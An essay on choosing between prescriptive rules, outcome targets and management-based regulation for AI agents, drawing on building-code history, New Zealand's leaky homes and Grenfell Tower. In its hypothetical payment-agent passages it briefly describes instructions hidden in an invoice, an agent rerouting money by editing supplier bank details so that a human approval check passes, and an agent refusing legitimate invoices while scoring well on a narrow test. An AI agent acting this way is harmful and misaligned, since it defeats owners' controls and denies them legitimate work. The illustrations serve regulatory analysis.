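# Prescriptive rules or performance standards for regulating autonomous AI agents

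## Three ways to write a safety rule

Safety regulation requires firms to keep their products, buildings and workplaces from hurting people. Regulators can specify the measure a firm must take, the result it must achieve, or how it must manage its own risks. Building authorities have several decades of experience with this choice. Regulators now face it with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with limited human direction.

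*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead 2002), a report on a workshop of American officials and researchers, traces regulating by results back to the Code of Hammurabi. For buildings, an international research council gave the standard definition in 1982 as thinking and working "in terms of ends rather than means" (quoted in Canadian Consulting Engineer's *The challenges of a performance based building code*). New Zealand put the principle into its Building Act of 1991. In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, Peter May (2004) found variants of it in American rules on air and water quality, food, pipelines and nuclear power, though many American rules still told firms exactly what to do.

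### One hazard, three rules

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads incoming invoices, matches them with orders and sends money from the company's account. The hazard is a payment that nobody with the right to do so has authorised. (The figures below are only for illustration.)

A **prescriptive rule** states the specific measure, material or control that a firm must use. For AI agents, such a rule might require a human to approve every payment above £500. An inspector can check this in an afternoon by searching the payment log for larger sums with no recorded approval. But the company still complies if an agent moves £9,800 in twenty payments of £490 without any human seeing them, or if a clerk approves three hundred requests a day without reading them.

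A **performance standard**, or outcome target, states the required result and leaves the means open, such as a rule that no more than one payment in 100,000 may be unauthorised. The company can use human approval, a fixed list of payees, a second AI system that reviews the first, or a method not yet invented. Checking compliance becomes the hard part. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, the probability of no failures in *n* payments would be (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent only when *n* reaches about 300,000. So a company needs about 300,000 payments without a failure before it can be 95 per cent confident of meeting the target, which takes 25 years at a thousand payments a month. Even this estimate assumes that failures are independent and that somebody notices every one.

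A **management-based rule** requires the firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it. The company would have to work out how its agent could misdirect money, decide what to do about each possibility, and keep records showing that it did. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes an example from the chemical industry. After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, American regulators began requiring firms that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures, certify them every year and audit compliance every three years. A regulator can also require a plan without requiring the firm to follow it, as Massachusetts did when it made heavy users of toxic chemicals write plans for using less.

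Coglianese and Lazer distinguish the three forms by the stage of a firm's activity they regulate. Management-based rules regulate its planning, prescriptive rules its actions, and performance standards its outputs. Coglianese and Lazer call prescriptive rules "technology-based", while other writers call them "design standards". For the payment agent, management-based rules would apply before anyone switches it on, prescriptive rules when it sends money, and performance standards afterwards, to the results in the accounts.

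Real rules don't fit neatly into these categories. Coglianese and colleagues place pure performance standards and pure design standards at opposite ends of a spectrum, and use railway rules to illustrate the range between them. A rule that plants beside the track must not become a fire hazard or block the view is a loose performance standard, because somebody has to judge whether a given plant breaks it. A rule that plants must stay at least three feet from the track is a tight one. The railway can still choose between shears and weedkiller, but the rule is already close to an instruction. Payment rules can vary in the same way, from "the agent shall pay only what its owner has authorised" to a numerical limit on one kind of error.

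### Why an agent is hard to describe in advance

The programmer of an ordinary payment program writes out the conditions under which money moves, and an inspector can in principle read them. Most AI agents run on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Its developers train it on large amounts of text, then on examples and feedback, without writing out what it will do when an invoice arrives. The agent produces its steps one at a time, each depending on everything it has read so far, so two invoices for the same sum with different wording can lead to different actions. A fraudster may also hide instructions to the agent in an invoice.

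An agent's risks depend as much on its tools as on its model. An agent that can also send email and edit the supplier database has several routes to the same bad result. It could change a supplier's bank details and then submit a proper £5,000 invoice for approval. A human's approval would satisfy the £500 rule, but the money would go to the wrong account. Whoever writes a prescriptive rule has to anticipate such routes. An outcome target covers all of them in one sentence, but test results are informative only if the test resembles the invoices and tools of real use. A plan addresses only the risks its writers thought of. When the developer replaces the model with a newer one, much of the evidence gathered on the old one loses its value, whichever kind of rule applies.

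### The layers of a building code

Builders met a version of this problem long ago. A legal duty to provide "adequate" light or fire resistance covers every possible building and tells nobody what to buy. Modern codes deal with it by stacking general duties on top of detailed recipes. New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment sets out the stack in MBIE's *Acceptable solutions and verification methods*, with artificial light as its example:

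1. The objective is to safeguard people from injury caused by poor lighting.
2. The functional requirement is that spaces people use must have enough artificial light for safe movement when daylight fails.
3. The performance criterion is at least 20 lux at floor level (lux is the unit for light falling on a surface).
4. The verification method points to a published standard for measuring that light.
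5. The acceptable solution is a table of watts of lighting per square metre of floor.

The upper three levels bind everyone. The lower two are optional, but they have legal force of another kind, because the local authority must accept a design that follows them. The general name for a published design or method of this sort is a **deemed-to-comply solution**. Australia's version is "Deemed-to-Satisfy", and ABCB's *NCC 2022 Volume Two* (2022), the part of the national code that covers houses, compares it to a recipe book. (ABCB is the Australian Building Codes Board.)

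A builder who departs from the recipe offers an **alternative solution** and must show that it meets the binding levels. This is called **verification**, and it can involve measurements, laboratory tests, computer models or expert opinion. The **verification burden** is the time, money and expertise that this requires from the builder and the authority. For lighting, the burden is trivial because someone can walk round with a light meter. The table specifies watts, so it has to assume how much light lamps give per watt. A builder whose lamps give more has a good reason to use the meter. Nobody can take such a reading for fire or earthquakes, so the burden is greater.

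Rules for the payment agent would fit into the same structure. The objective would be to protect people from losing money. The functional requirement would be that the agent pay only what its owner has authorised, and the criterion would be no more than one failure in 100,000. Human approval for payments above £500 could then be a deemed-to-comply solution at the lowest level. A company could adopt it and have nothing more to prove, or propose another solution and provide evidence for it. It is harder to say whether regulators could responsibly publish such a solution, because it would have to prevent the workarounds described in the last section.

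### Which route builders take

On paper these are performance codes. In use they are hybrids, because most builders take most of their building from the recipe.

Australia has had such a code since 1996. The Australian Treasury's *National Construction Code Modernisation Project Interim Report* (2026) found that industry "increasingly defaults" to the published recipes even where better or cheaper options exist. Builders regard alternative solutions as uncertain, costly and risky, and whether a certifier accepts one varies from state to state. One supplier described a ten-year effort to get approval for a building system that might have cut building costs by more than a tenth. The finding rests on 213 written submissions, a few workshops and 21 discussions with industry figures. These don't measure how widespread the problem is, and people with a grievance tend to write in. But the finding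 agrees with MBIE's *Smarter Compliance Pathways* (2018), which drew on interviews and workshops in New Zealand and reported that acceptable solutions "have created a comfort zone".

Actual counts of how often builders use alternative solutions are old. The CIE's *Benefits of building regulation reform*, a 2012 study by the Centre for International Economics, an Australian consultancy, cites a government estimate that about 10 per cent of building work used them in 1999, mostly on larger projects, when the code was only three years old. The builders' trade association HIA (2023) says that nearly all Australian buildings now include some alternative solution, particularly apartment blocks and commercial buildings. These claims can both be true, because a tower that follows the recipe for hundreds of provisions but departs from it for the atrium's smoke exhaust still counts as a building with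 an alternative solution. HIA also concedes that uptake has been lower than expected, and it points out that many recipes began as alternative solutions that builders used so often that they were added to the code.

The economics explain a good deal of this. In the case studies that the CIE collected, alternative solutions saved roughly 1 to 5 per cent of construction cost where anyone could put a figure on it. On the $300 million State Library of Victoria the saving was about $3 million, which pays for a lot of fire engineering. The same percentages on a $400,000 house come to between $4,000 and $20,000, and a consultant's report and a delayed approval can swallow that. (These were mostly stadiums, casinos, museums and shopping centres, so nobody should read the range as an average for the industry.)

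Regulators can also reach this hybrid by starting with a prescriptive rule. Coglianese and colleagues describe "equivalency clauses", which let a firm opt out of such a rule if it can show that its own method performs comparably. A prescriptive code with this clause gives the firm nearly the same choice as a performance code with a deemed-to-comply solution, although the two are written differently in law. Under either code, the firm can follow the published method or pay to prove that its own is as good.

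### What each form is supposed to achieve

May went through the literature and tabulated how performance standards should compare with prescriptive rules. In condensed form:

| Criterion | Expected effect of moving to performance standards |
|---|---|
| Reaching the regulatory goal | Better, but firms have little incentive to exceed the minimum |
| Flexibility of means | Greater |
| Innovation | Stronger incentives, depending on the industry and on what innovation costs |
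| Consistency | At risk, since inspectors may differ on what is acceptable |
| Predictability | May fall; published codes of practice help |
| Cost to government | Uncertain |
| Cost to firms | Lower or unchanged, though some firms choose dearer alternatives |
| Cost to the public | Lower or unchanged, mostly by presumption |
| Who remains exposed to harm | Mixed; area-wide averages can hide local "hot spots" |
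| Fairness between firms | Uncertain; large firms may find alternatives easier to develop |

May advises readers to treat the entries as "a set of hypotheses about expected effects". He regards only greater flexibility and potentially lower compliance costs for firms as relatively predictable. The other effects depend on how a government designs and runs the system. None of the studies he reviewed had examined what the public pays.

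Even the second of May's two safer predictions looks doubtful in the Australian record. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, surveyed building surveyors for a 2004 report. On balance, they agreed that the performance code had encouraged innovation and design freedom, but disagreed that it had sped up approvals or improved building quality. They split about evenly on whether it had reduced compliance costs. By 2026 the Australian Treasury was listing the shift to performance-based regulation among the causes of rising compliance costs, because each project now needs more consultants and its own assessment. May did write "potential", which is real for a casino but seems to have been much weaker for an ordinary house.

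*Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, by Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, argues that firms know better than regulators which steps will work in their own business, and that design standards often discourage or outlaw better methods. Performance standards also avoid mandating a single technology, which costs some firms too much and requires too little of others. But under a design standard, a firm that installs the mandated device knows it has complied. Participants in the 2002 workshop observed that small firms in particular may prefer to be told what to do, because searching for a method costs money. Some participants also thought design standards might be better where the stakes are high and existing technology is known to work.

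Someone at the workshop called prescriptive rules a fig leaf, because how much safety a prescribed measure provides may be unknown and may never have been examined. The £500 threshold, for example, is easy to enforce, but enforcing it doesn't establish how many unauthorised payments it prevents.

Management-based rules also leave decisions to the people who know the process. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers are more likely to find their own rules reasonable, and so to obey them. The weak point is firms' incentives, because firms know more than the regulator but do not bear all the harm they cause and have no particular reason to share what they know.

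All of this rests more on theory than on evidence. The workshop participants complained in 2002 that hardly anyone had measured whether performance standards work better than the alternatives. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese 2017) still described the reasons for preferring performance standards as "largely theoretical and conjectural".

### When each form can work

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who contributed to much of this literature, stated the main condition for performance-based regulation in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. He wrote that such regulation "only works when regulated firms' performance can be assured". He was writing about Volkswagen, whose diesel engines passed the laboratory emissions test but polluted far more on the road.

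The condition can also fail without fraud. Most performance standards rely on a **proxy test**, which measures something that stands in for the outcome that matters, and firms can pass it in good faith and still miss the outcome. American air bags first had to protect a crash-test dummy the size of an average man. They did, but they killed some children and smaller adults in minor accidents. A standard can also lead firms to neglect goals it doesn't mention. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* gives the example of the child-resistant medicine bottle, which adults found so hard to open that many left the cap off. Similarly, a payment agent that refused half of all legitimate invoices could score very well on a test that counted only unauthorised payments.

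Outcome targets are hardest to apply to rare disasters. Nobody can measure how a nuclear plant performs in a meltdown that has not happened, so the firm has to predict it, generally with a simulation it built or paid for. One workshop participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms present their models in ways that favour their own proposals without quite lying. Outcome targets are also difficult for officials, who must name an acceptable amount of harm. May cites a survey of American officials who help to draft building codes, in which only 20 per cent were comfortable putting a number on acceptable loss of life.

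Coglianese and Lazer turn these considerations into two tests. The first is whether the government can cheaply measure the outcome, or a proxy that tracks it closely. If it can, a performance standard is viable. The second is whether the regulated firms run similar operations on stable technology. If they do, the regulator can find one good method and require it of all of them, so a prescriptive rule is viable. Where outcomes are expensive to measure and firms are varied or fast-changing, neither works well, and the theoretical case for management-based rules is strongest. Coglianese and Lazer call the benefits of these rules potential, because firms still have to take the public's goals seriously when they plan, and then do what they planned.

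AI agents differ widely because companies set them up in very different ways, and the underlying models change fast. For this reason, Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for management-based regulation of AI and call fixed barriers unrealistic. The payment example suggests that the best type of rule may differ from one part of an agent to another. A bank transfer is much the same operation whichever agent requests it, and a required control on the transfer does not depend on how the agent came to request it. A regulator can also count everyday errors from the accounts, but cannot count a rare, very large theft until it has happened.

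May calls accountability for results the "Achilles' heel" of performance-based regulation, but the other two forms are open to the same objection. An easily inspected control may achieve little, and a well-kept plan may be a bad one. The useful questions about any working regime are therefore fairly concrete. What did the authority measure, and was it the harm itself or a proxy? Who did the checking, and who paid them? How much money, time and scarce expertise did the checking take? Who had professional discretion, meaning the freedom to judge what was safe enough? When the rule failed, did an inspector find out first, or did the people it was meant to protect?

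## New Zealand's leaky homes

In January 1993 New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building bylaws with a performance code. Over the next decade or so, builders put up tens of thousands of houses that let in rain and rotted. In *Weathertight buildings* (2012), the economists Zuccollo and Hensen observe that many people treat the episode as the standard example of how not to regulate by performance, but they doubt that verdict. Some of their reasons are good, but one is a calculation that treats costs and benefits differently.

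### The 1991 reform

The change took more than a decade. Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, traces it to the late 1970s, when builders began to complain about heavy-handed controls. A review office opened in 1982. A 1986 review called the existing controls "multi-leveled, disparate and inefficient" and found that they left builders little scope for cheaper alternatives, and a commission proposed the new system in 1988. Through the Building Act 1991, the government hoped to make the industry more innovative and efficient. It also wanted a single national code and an end to the councils' monopoly on inspection.

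Peter Mumford, a Treasury adviser who wrote his doctoral thesis on the reform, explains the arrangement in *Best Practice Regulation* (Mumford 2011). The reform kept the old prescriptive standards and renamed them "acceptable solutions". A builder who proposed an alternative solution had to satisfy the council that there were reasonable grounds for thinking the design met the code, whose wording was sometimes very general. If the council was unsure, it could ask for a ruling from the Building Industry Authority, a new central agency funded by fees on building approvals.

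Councils had little guidance for judging whether a wall would keep out rain. The code gave few details about external moisture, and there were no approved methods for making a wall weathertight. The scheme for certifying branded products such as cladding was inadequate. The Act also didn't specify any inspections during construction, in contrast, May notes, to the practice in many other places.

Owners could also hire a private certifier instead of using the council, and the council then had to accept the certifier's certificate. Certifiers needed approval from the Building Industry Authority and had to carry insurance. Owners were responsible for choosing a good certifier, and the Act gave them no specific legal protection against defects.

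### How the walls failed

From the mid-1990s a Mediterranean style of house became popular, especially in the big cities. Land there was expensive, and a house in this style could be larger for the size of its plot. Many had more than one storey, with balconies enclosed in the same cladding as the walls. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and much of its heavy rain comes with strong wind. The damage happened in stages:

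1. The houses had no eaves, so nothing sheltered the tops of the walls from wind-driven rain.
2. The walls had monolithic cladding, a continuous skin of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene. Water got in through cracks and joints, especially where builders had skimped on sealant or on flashings (the strips that cover a junction and shed water).
3. Many walls had no drainage cavity, the gap behind the cladding that lets water run out and the frame dry. Water that got in stayed in.
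4. The trapped water softened and rotted the timber frame. From 1995 the timber was often untreated, which made the damage much worse.

Zuccollo and Hensen point out that people adopted the Mediterranean style and untreated framing at different times and for different reasons, and that building practice gradually changed until the usual defences against moisture were gone. Nobody chose the combination, and even those who warned about individual changes did not foresee how the changes would act together. A builder called back to a leak would probably have replaced the faulty part without suspecting the design of the whole wall.

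The leaks would have been cheap to prevent. According to the Hunn report, an official inquiry into the leaks, builders said that flashings and a way for walls to drain and dry would have added little to the price of a building.

The rot could also go unnoticed for decades. Mosley (2025), in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*, describes a complex of 61 townhouses built in Mount Albert, Auckland, around 2000. The defects, which emerged in 2024, included bad flashings, missing cavities, and joists that ran out through the cladding with only sealant and a textured coating to keep the water out. Some structural parts had become unsafe. The price of a unit fell from a peak of NZ$850,000 to about NZ$420,000 at the next recorded sale. Mosley puts the loss for the complex at NZ$26.2 million, assuming every unit lost as much as that one. The law bars claims more than ten years after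 the faulty work, so the owners had no legal remedy.

With delays like this, estimates of the number of affected homes kept growing. In the early 2000s, reports suggested up to 18,000 homes, plus numerous apartment buildings. A more thorough estimate by the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), produced for the government in 2009, put the number of failed dwellings from 1992 to 2008 at between 22,000 and 89,000, with a consensus forecast of 42,000. Repairing those 42,000 would cost $11.3 billion in 2008 dollars, including legal and other costs, or about $270,000 each. Mosley cites other building experts who put the bill at $23 billion, using the upper figure of 89,000.

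### Who was checking

The Building Industry Authority commissioned the Hunn report in 2002, and a parliamentary committee held its own inquiry. Both concluded that the system as a whole had failed.

The Hunn report attributed much of the trouble to a lack of accountability. A large site could have more than fifty subcontractors, and cladders, plumbers and flashing installers had to work in the right order under time and cost pressure. A common complaint was that "no-one takes overall responsibility for the project anymore". When owners sued, the building inspector bore most of the responsibility, which the report considered a poor reflection of how buildings actually go wrong.

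The parliamentary committee partly blamed overreliance on market competition. According to May, neither councils nor private certifiers could judge how an unfamiliar cladding would perform, and they had little guidance from above, so their decisions varied from place to place. Developers could build in a district with a lenient council, then choose between that council and a private certifier. Many councils were reluctant to be strict because they wanted development. May calls the result "a race to the bottom" in approval standards, especially for alternative designs. The certifiers were also poorly trained, and the Authority had not vetted them properly.

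It is hard to say how much of the damage private certification caused, because councils also approved applications with too little detail about cladding and certified finished houses without completing the inspections. Comparing leak rates in houses approved by councils and by certifiers would help, but neither May nor Mosley does this. Still, a checker who depends on the developer for work has a reason to be lenient. England has also let builders choose private inspectors, and some proposals for AI would let developers choose among licensed private regulators.

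Compulsory insurance could have encouraged certifiers to be careful, since insurers have reason to avoid careless ones. But insurers pulled out once the scale of the problem was clear, and many certifiers had to stop work, including the second-largest in Auckland.

### Would the old bylaws have prevented it?

Neither inquiry recommended bringing the bylaws back. The Hunn report argued that the Act had given builders room to find new and cheaper methods but had failed to make anyone accountable for the results.

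May argues that the leaks would probably have happened under prescriptive rules too, but that someone would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis. His main evidence comes from Canada and the United States. Vancouver, in British Columbia, had similar problems with exterior cladding under more prescriptive rules, and the authorities there stopped the use of the cladding method until Canada had updated its code. Similar problems in parts of the United States led to class actions against the manufacturers and tighter requirements in the model building code. In New Zealand, the symptoms began to appear in the mid-1990s, but the Hunn inquiry did not start until 2002.

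A few foreign cases can't establish what would have happened in New Zealand, and May admits that the question depends on a counterfactual. But Mumford's work suggests why prescriptive rules might have caught the problem sooner. Under the old system, committees of technical experts and community representatives revised the building standards by consensus, usually a little at a time. A new cladding would have needed such a committee's approval, and there would have been an obvious place to report leaks. The 1991 Act handed these decisions to councils, certifiers, designers and builders across the country, each of whom saw only some of the houses. Mumford's thesis, *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, concludes that the reform displaced the institutions that had pooled knowledge about risk, and that no new ones replaced them.

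The timber frames are a reason not to idealise the old prescriptive method, which is only as good as its specifications. Untreated pine became common because a 1995 change to the national standard for timber treatment allowed it. That standard was a published specification, so the standard-setters themselves had removed one of the defences against rot.

May's view seems largely right. The way New Zealand ran its performance code allowed builders to repeat the defects for about ten years, though the code itself did not create them. However, the weak checking was linked to the reform, because the government adopted performance rules partly to reduce the role of the state and the burden of enforcement. A government that adopts a performance code to save money on supervision will be tempted to skip the supervision the code needs to work.

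### Regulation as an experiment

Mumford argues more broadly that any new system of regulation is an experiment, because nobody can predict how it will work in all circumstances. The 1991 Act was an experiment in two ways, because it was an unusually pure version of a new kind of regulation and its purpose was to encourage builders to try new methods.

Hardly anyone treated it as an experiment at the time. Apparently no one formally assessed the risks of monolithic cladding, even though information from overseas was available. Regulators had no robust system for finding out how the new walls performed in occupied homes. The people who had to judge whether a design was safe enough lacked the expertise, and either nobody noticed or nobody acted.

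Mumford tests whether a routine review could have caught these weaknesses by scoring the 1991 system as an assessor might have done in the mid-1990s, using a list of regulatory principles from the New Zealand Treasury. He thinks the assessor would have approved of the system's flexibility and support for growth, but would have worried about the missing risk assessment, the poor feedback and the regulators' lack of capability. But he doubts the assessor would have found much wrong with accountability, which was the central fault according to the Hunn report. He acknowledges that the exercise involves hindsight.

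In his thesis, he proposes treating new technologies as explicit experiments. For cladding, this might have meant allowing a new system on a few hundred houses and measuring the moisture in their frames for several winters before allowing it on thousands. He concedes that this may be hard to arrange. Where regulators can't manage it, they may have to go back to slow trial and error in high-risk areas and accept less innovation as a result.

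### Was the reform worth its cost?

Layton asks a question that the figure of $11.3 billion does not answer, which is whether the country as a whole lost by the reform. PwC had estimated the bill for repairs. A cost-benefit analysis has to compare the reform with what would have happened without it, and it has to count the benefits. Layton, who was then chair of New Zealand's electricity regulator, makes a series of rough adjustments:

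| Adjustment | Cost left (NZ$ billion) |
|---|---|
| PwC's estimate, in 2008 prices | 11.3 |
| Convert to 1991 prices, since the relevant building price index had risen by 102 per cent | 5.6 |
| Discount to 1991 at 8 per cent a year, with repairs spread evenly over 1993–2020 | 1.9 |
| Take off 23 per cent for leaks that the old system would also have allowed | 1.46 |
| Take off sales tax, which only moves money from owners to the government | 1.30 |
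| Add 10 per cent for buildings other than homes | 1.43 |

Much of the result comes from discounting, which gives less weight to money the further in the future it falls. At 8 per cent, a repair costing $100 in 2020 counts as only $9.94 in 1991. The 23 per cent comes from May's argument. Layton assumes that the problem would have gone unnoticed for three years under the old system, and that the leaks were spread evenly over the thirteen years from 1993 to 2005, so three years account for 23 per cent of them.

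He then turns to the benefits. In those thirteen years New Zealand put up buildings worth $77.44 billion in 1991 prices. Dividing $1.43 billion by $77.44 billion gives about 1.8 per cent. So if the freedom to innovate made building on average 1.8 per cent more productive, the gain would have covered the cost of the leaks. Layton considers this a modest requirement, and he concludes that the reform may have been worthwhile in spite of everything. Zuccollo and Hensen rely on this result when they call the evidence of a net loss inconclusive. (They give the figure as 1.8 per cent "per annum", which could suggest productivity growing by that much every year. Layton means an average gain over the whole period.)

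However, Layton discounts the costs to 1991 but not the building work, so a dollar spent on repairing a house in 2005 counts for about 32 cents while a dollar saved on a house that year counts in full. Spreading the $77.44 billion evenly over 1993 to 2005 and discounting it in the same way as the repairs reduces it to about $40.4 billion. The break-even gain is then 1.43 ÷ 40.4, or roughly 3.5 per cent, nearly twice Layton's figure.

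Other assumptions raise the break-even gain. With no discounting on either side, it is about 5.4 per cent, because discounting favours the reform by reducing the weight of repair costs, which come after the houses are built. With discounting on both sides but the $23 billion estimate of repair costs, it is about 7 per cent. None of these figures includes the effects of mould and financial stress on people's health, which Layton mentions but does not try to quantify.

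Nobody seems to have measured whether New Zealand gained 3.5 per cent. The Australian case studies in the last section found savings of roughly 1 to 5 per cent of construction cost, but only on projects that used alternative solutions, and most of those were large. The break-even figure is an average over all building work, including every house built the old way. The reform may have saved money in other ways, such as by giving the country a single code, so a net benefit remains possible, but it looks a good deal less likely than Layton's 1.8 per cent suggests. Layton himself calls the sums rough, and says that New Zealand would have been much better off with the innovation and without the leaks.

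### Who paid

A national total also doesn't show who paid. New Zealand law applied **joint and several liability**, which lets an owner recover the whole loss from any party at fault. If a negligent builder can't pay, the others at fault must cover the builder's share. Many of the builders and architects had traded through limited companies that no longer existed by the time the walls rotted. Councils still existed and could raise money from local property taxes, so they often paid far more than their share.

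In March 2010 the Court of Appeal held that councils owed owners a duty of care, which exposed them to very large claims. The next year Parliament approved a rescue package. Central government and a participating council would each pay a quarter of the approved repair costs, and the owner would pay the rest and give up the right to sue either of them. Layton worries that people will come to expect more rescues like this and so take bigger risks. Zuccollo and Hensen, following the economist Brian Easton, think the original law failed mainly because it had no plan for large losses that fall on a small group. They argue that a law can benefit the country on average and still not survive the anger of the people it ruins.

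### What the 2004 Act changed

Parliament replaced the 1991 Act in 2004. Mumford's thesis describes the new system as "still performance-based but more conservative". Builders could still propose alternative solutions, and joint and several liability stayed.

The bigger changes were to how buildings were checked. Councils now had to be accredited, which meant an outside body assessed their technical skills, resources and procedures. The new Act also provided for a register of licensed building practitioners (Su, *Review of Performance-Based Fire Safety Regulations in Selected Countries*, 2021). Private organisations could still apply to approve buildings, but they needed arrangements to protect consumers. None had registered when Layton wrote in 2011, so in practice certifiers no longer competed with councils.

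Accreditation did not solve the shortage of expertise. Sixty-nine councils handled about 70,000 building consents a year, an average of about 1,000 each, and most outside the big cities handled fewer. Layton thought most councils were too small to maintain a full range of specialists efficiently. The new Act also did not settle who was responsible for what. A government review in 2009 found that many designers thought meeting the code was the builder's job, while builders thought it was the council's.

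### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

Recent governments have been more worried about delay and cost. In October 2025 Parliament amended the Building Act to let people build detached houses of less than 70 square metres without a building consent, provided that authorised professionals do the work and keep records. From 7 September 2026, plumbers and drainlayers could apply for the right to certify their own work without a further inspection. The building minister announced this in *Speech* (New Zealand Government, 2026) and reported that 97.8 per cent of about 87,000 inspections in the June quarter had taken place within three working days. That is a good record on speed, but it doesn't measure whether inspectors would spot a missing flashing.

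A larger reform, the New Zealand Government's *Building Amendment Bill*, is before Parliament. It would replace joint and several liability with **proportionate liability**, under which each party at fault pays only its own share. In the New Zealand Government's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026), the minister then responsible, Chris Penk, said that councils had been paying for defects they "did not cause". This is a little misleading, because a council is liable only if its own failings contributed to the damage. But it may then have to pay for the other parties' failings too, and the government argues that this makes councils slow and overcautious.

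Under the new rule, if a builder has gone bankrupt, the builder's share of the loss would fall on the homeowner. The bill therefore requires a warranty for most residential work worth $100,000 or more, covering defective work for at least one year and structural defects for ten. Architects, engineers and other design professionals would need indemnity insurance. But Gould points out in *Proportionate liability a paradigm shift in accountability for defective building work* that large apartment complexes would not need warranties. A ten-year warranty also would not have helped the owners in Mount Albert, because the defects in their homes emerged after more than twenty years.

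The bill would also allow councils to hand their consenting work to private bodies. The council would choose the private body, rather than the developer as in the 1990s. Before the 2026 election, the National Party, which led the government, promised to go further. Authorities would have to accept statements from qualified experts, if these met set requirements, as evidence that commercial building work complies with the code. Councils had a similar duty to accept private certificates under the 1991 Act, so much would depend on how strictly the government decided who was qualified.

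The bill passed its first reading on 2 July 2026, and MBIE's *Building Amendment Bill introduced to support faster, fairer building system* (2026) gives 15 November as the deadline for public submissions. Its prospects are uncertain because, according to Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026), the prime minister now needs the support of the small Opportunity Party to stay in power.

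If the bill passes, homeowners' protection will depend heavily on insurers. The bill would let the government suspend the warranty and insurance requirements for up to two years at a time if cover became too expensive or insurers withdrew, as they did when they stopped covering private certifiers in the early 2000s. Proportionate liability would still apply during a suspension. A family whose house was built in that period could therefore be left with a bankrupt builder, no warranty, and a council that owed only its own share of the loss.

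## Grenfell Tower: tests, guidance and the law

On 14 June 2017 a fire in one flat of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block in west London, spread up and around the outside of the building and killed 72 people. The trade magazine Building reported in *Construction’s day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry* that a public inquiry blamed the deaths on decades of government failure, careless construction and dishonest manufacturers.

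New Zealand's builders had no approved method for keeping rain out of a wall. English builders had far more help with fire, including detailed guidance, two kinds of laboratory test and several organisations that issued certificates, but all of it failed at Grenfell Tower.

The tower was a concrete building whose walls could not burn until a refurbishment between 2012 and 2016, when contractors covered them with foam insulation and then with aluminium composite panels. Each panel had 3 mm of polyethylene, a highly combustible plastic, between two aluminium sheets, each 0.5 mm thick. The inquiry found that these panels were the main reason the flames spread so quickly, and that the foam contributed.

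### The law and the guidance

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) explains that the refurbishment was subject to B4(1) of the Building Regulations, a functional requirement that external walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire" across their surface and to neighbouring buildings. What counted as adequate depended on the building's height, use and position. The regulations specified no figures or materials.

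Designers turned to Approved Document B, the government's guidance on fire safety. It looked like New Zealand's acceptable solutions, but it gave builders less protection. If a case came to court, following the guidance counted in a builder's favour and departing from it counted against them, but a builder who followed all of it could still have broken the law.

For a building with a storey 18 metres or more above the ground, the guidance described two routes to compliance:

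- On the "linear route", the designer checked the wall one material at a time. The outer surface above 18 metres had to have a rating of Class 0, or B-s3, d2 or better on the European scale. Insulation had to be of "limited combustibility", a category that excludes plastic foams. Barriers had to close off the cavities inside the wall at each floor and around the windows.
- On the test route, a laboratory built the whole wall on a rig and set fire to it under a British Standard, BS 8414. The wall then had to meet criteria in BR 135, a guide from the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which also ran the tests.

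A designer could also show compliance in other ways. In 2014 the Building Control Alliance, which represented building inspectors, suggested a "desktop study", in which an accredited laboratory would use existing data to predict whether a wall would pass. A year later the Alliance allowed any "suitably qualified fire specialist" to write one, without saying what qualifications were needed. Nobody used a desktop study for Grenfell Tower. Most witnesses who discussed the tower's design either thought the team had taken the linear route or did not know which route it had taken.

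### Class 0

To rate a product Class 0, a laboratory exposes small samples to heat and flame and measures how much they add to the fire and how far flames travel across the surface. A metal skin can do well in these tests even with plastic behind it. In 1997 a laboratory's results qualified an earlier version of the Grenfell panel for Class 0, although three-quarters of its thickness was polyethylene.

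On the Inquiry's reading, the linear route therefore set no requirement for a panel's core, because the requirement for outer surfaces covered only the panel's face and the requirement for limited combustibility covered only insulation. Lawyers for some of the bereaved and survivors argued that the core counted as "filler", a word that appears in the paragraph on insulation. The Inquiry disagreed, because in context the word meant material for plugging occasional gaps. The main advantage of a prescriptive rule is that anyone can check it, and this rule lost that advantage because it took a public inquiry to settle whether it applied to a 3 mm combustible core.

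The weakness of Class 0 was known before the fire. In a large test for the government in 2001, BRE found that panels of this kind burned violently, but the government did not publish the result or drop Class 0. In 2013 BRE warned in a new edition of BR 135 that such panels generally resist flames on their surface but can carry fire up a building once they are alight. The next year the Building Control Alliance pointed out that a surface rating does not show that a material won't burn. But Class 0 stayed in the guidance, and many people in the industry believed that a Class 0 panel was safe on any building. The Inquiry concluded that Class 0 had never been an appropriate standard for these panels.

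### BS 8414

The large-scale test was much closer to the outcome that mattered. The laboratory builds a section of the complete wall, with its panels, insulation, barriers and supports, and lights a fire at the bottom. The wall fails if the temperature at sensors higher up goes above 600°C within a set time, or if flames go over the top of the rig.

A pass applies only to the combination of parts tested. Different panels in front of the same insulation might let in more air or melt sooner, so they would need a new test. This is reasonable for somebody designing one building, but very inconvenient for a company that wants to sell one insulation board for hundreds of different walls.

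Even a properly tested wall might not have been safe enough. English guidance assumed that a fire would stay in the flat where it started, so residents elsewhere could stay put and wait for the fire brigade. This assumption is sensible in a concrete tower, where flames may reach the flat above through the windows but rarely go much further. But if the outside is covered in a continuous layer of combustible material, fire can spread between all the flats. The BR 135 criteria allowed some spread of flame, and as far as the Inquiry could tell, nobody had considered whether that amount was compatible with telling people to stay in their homes.

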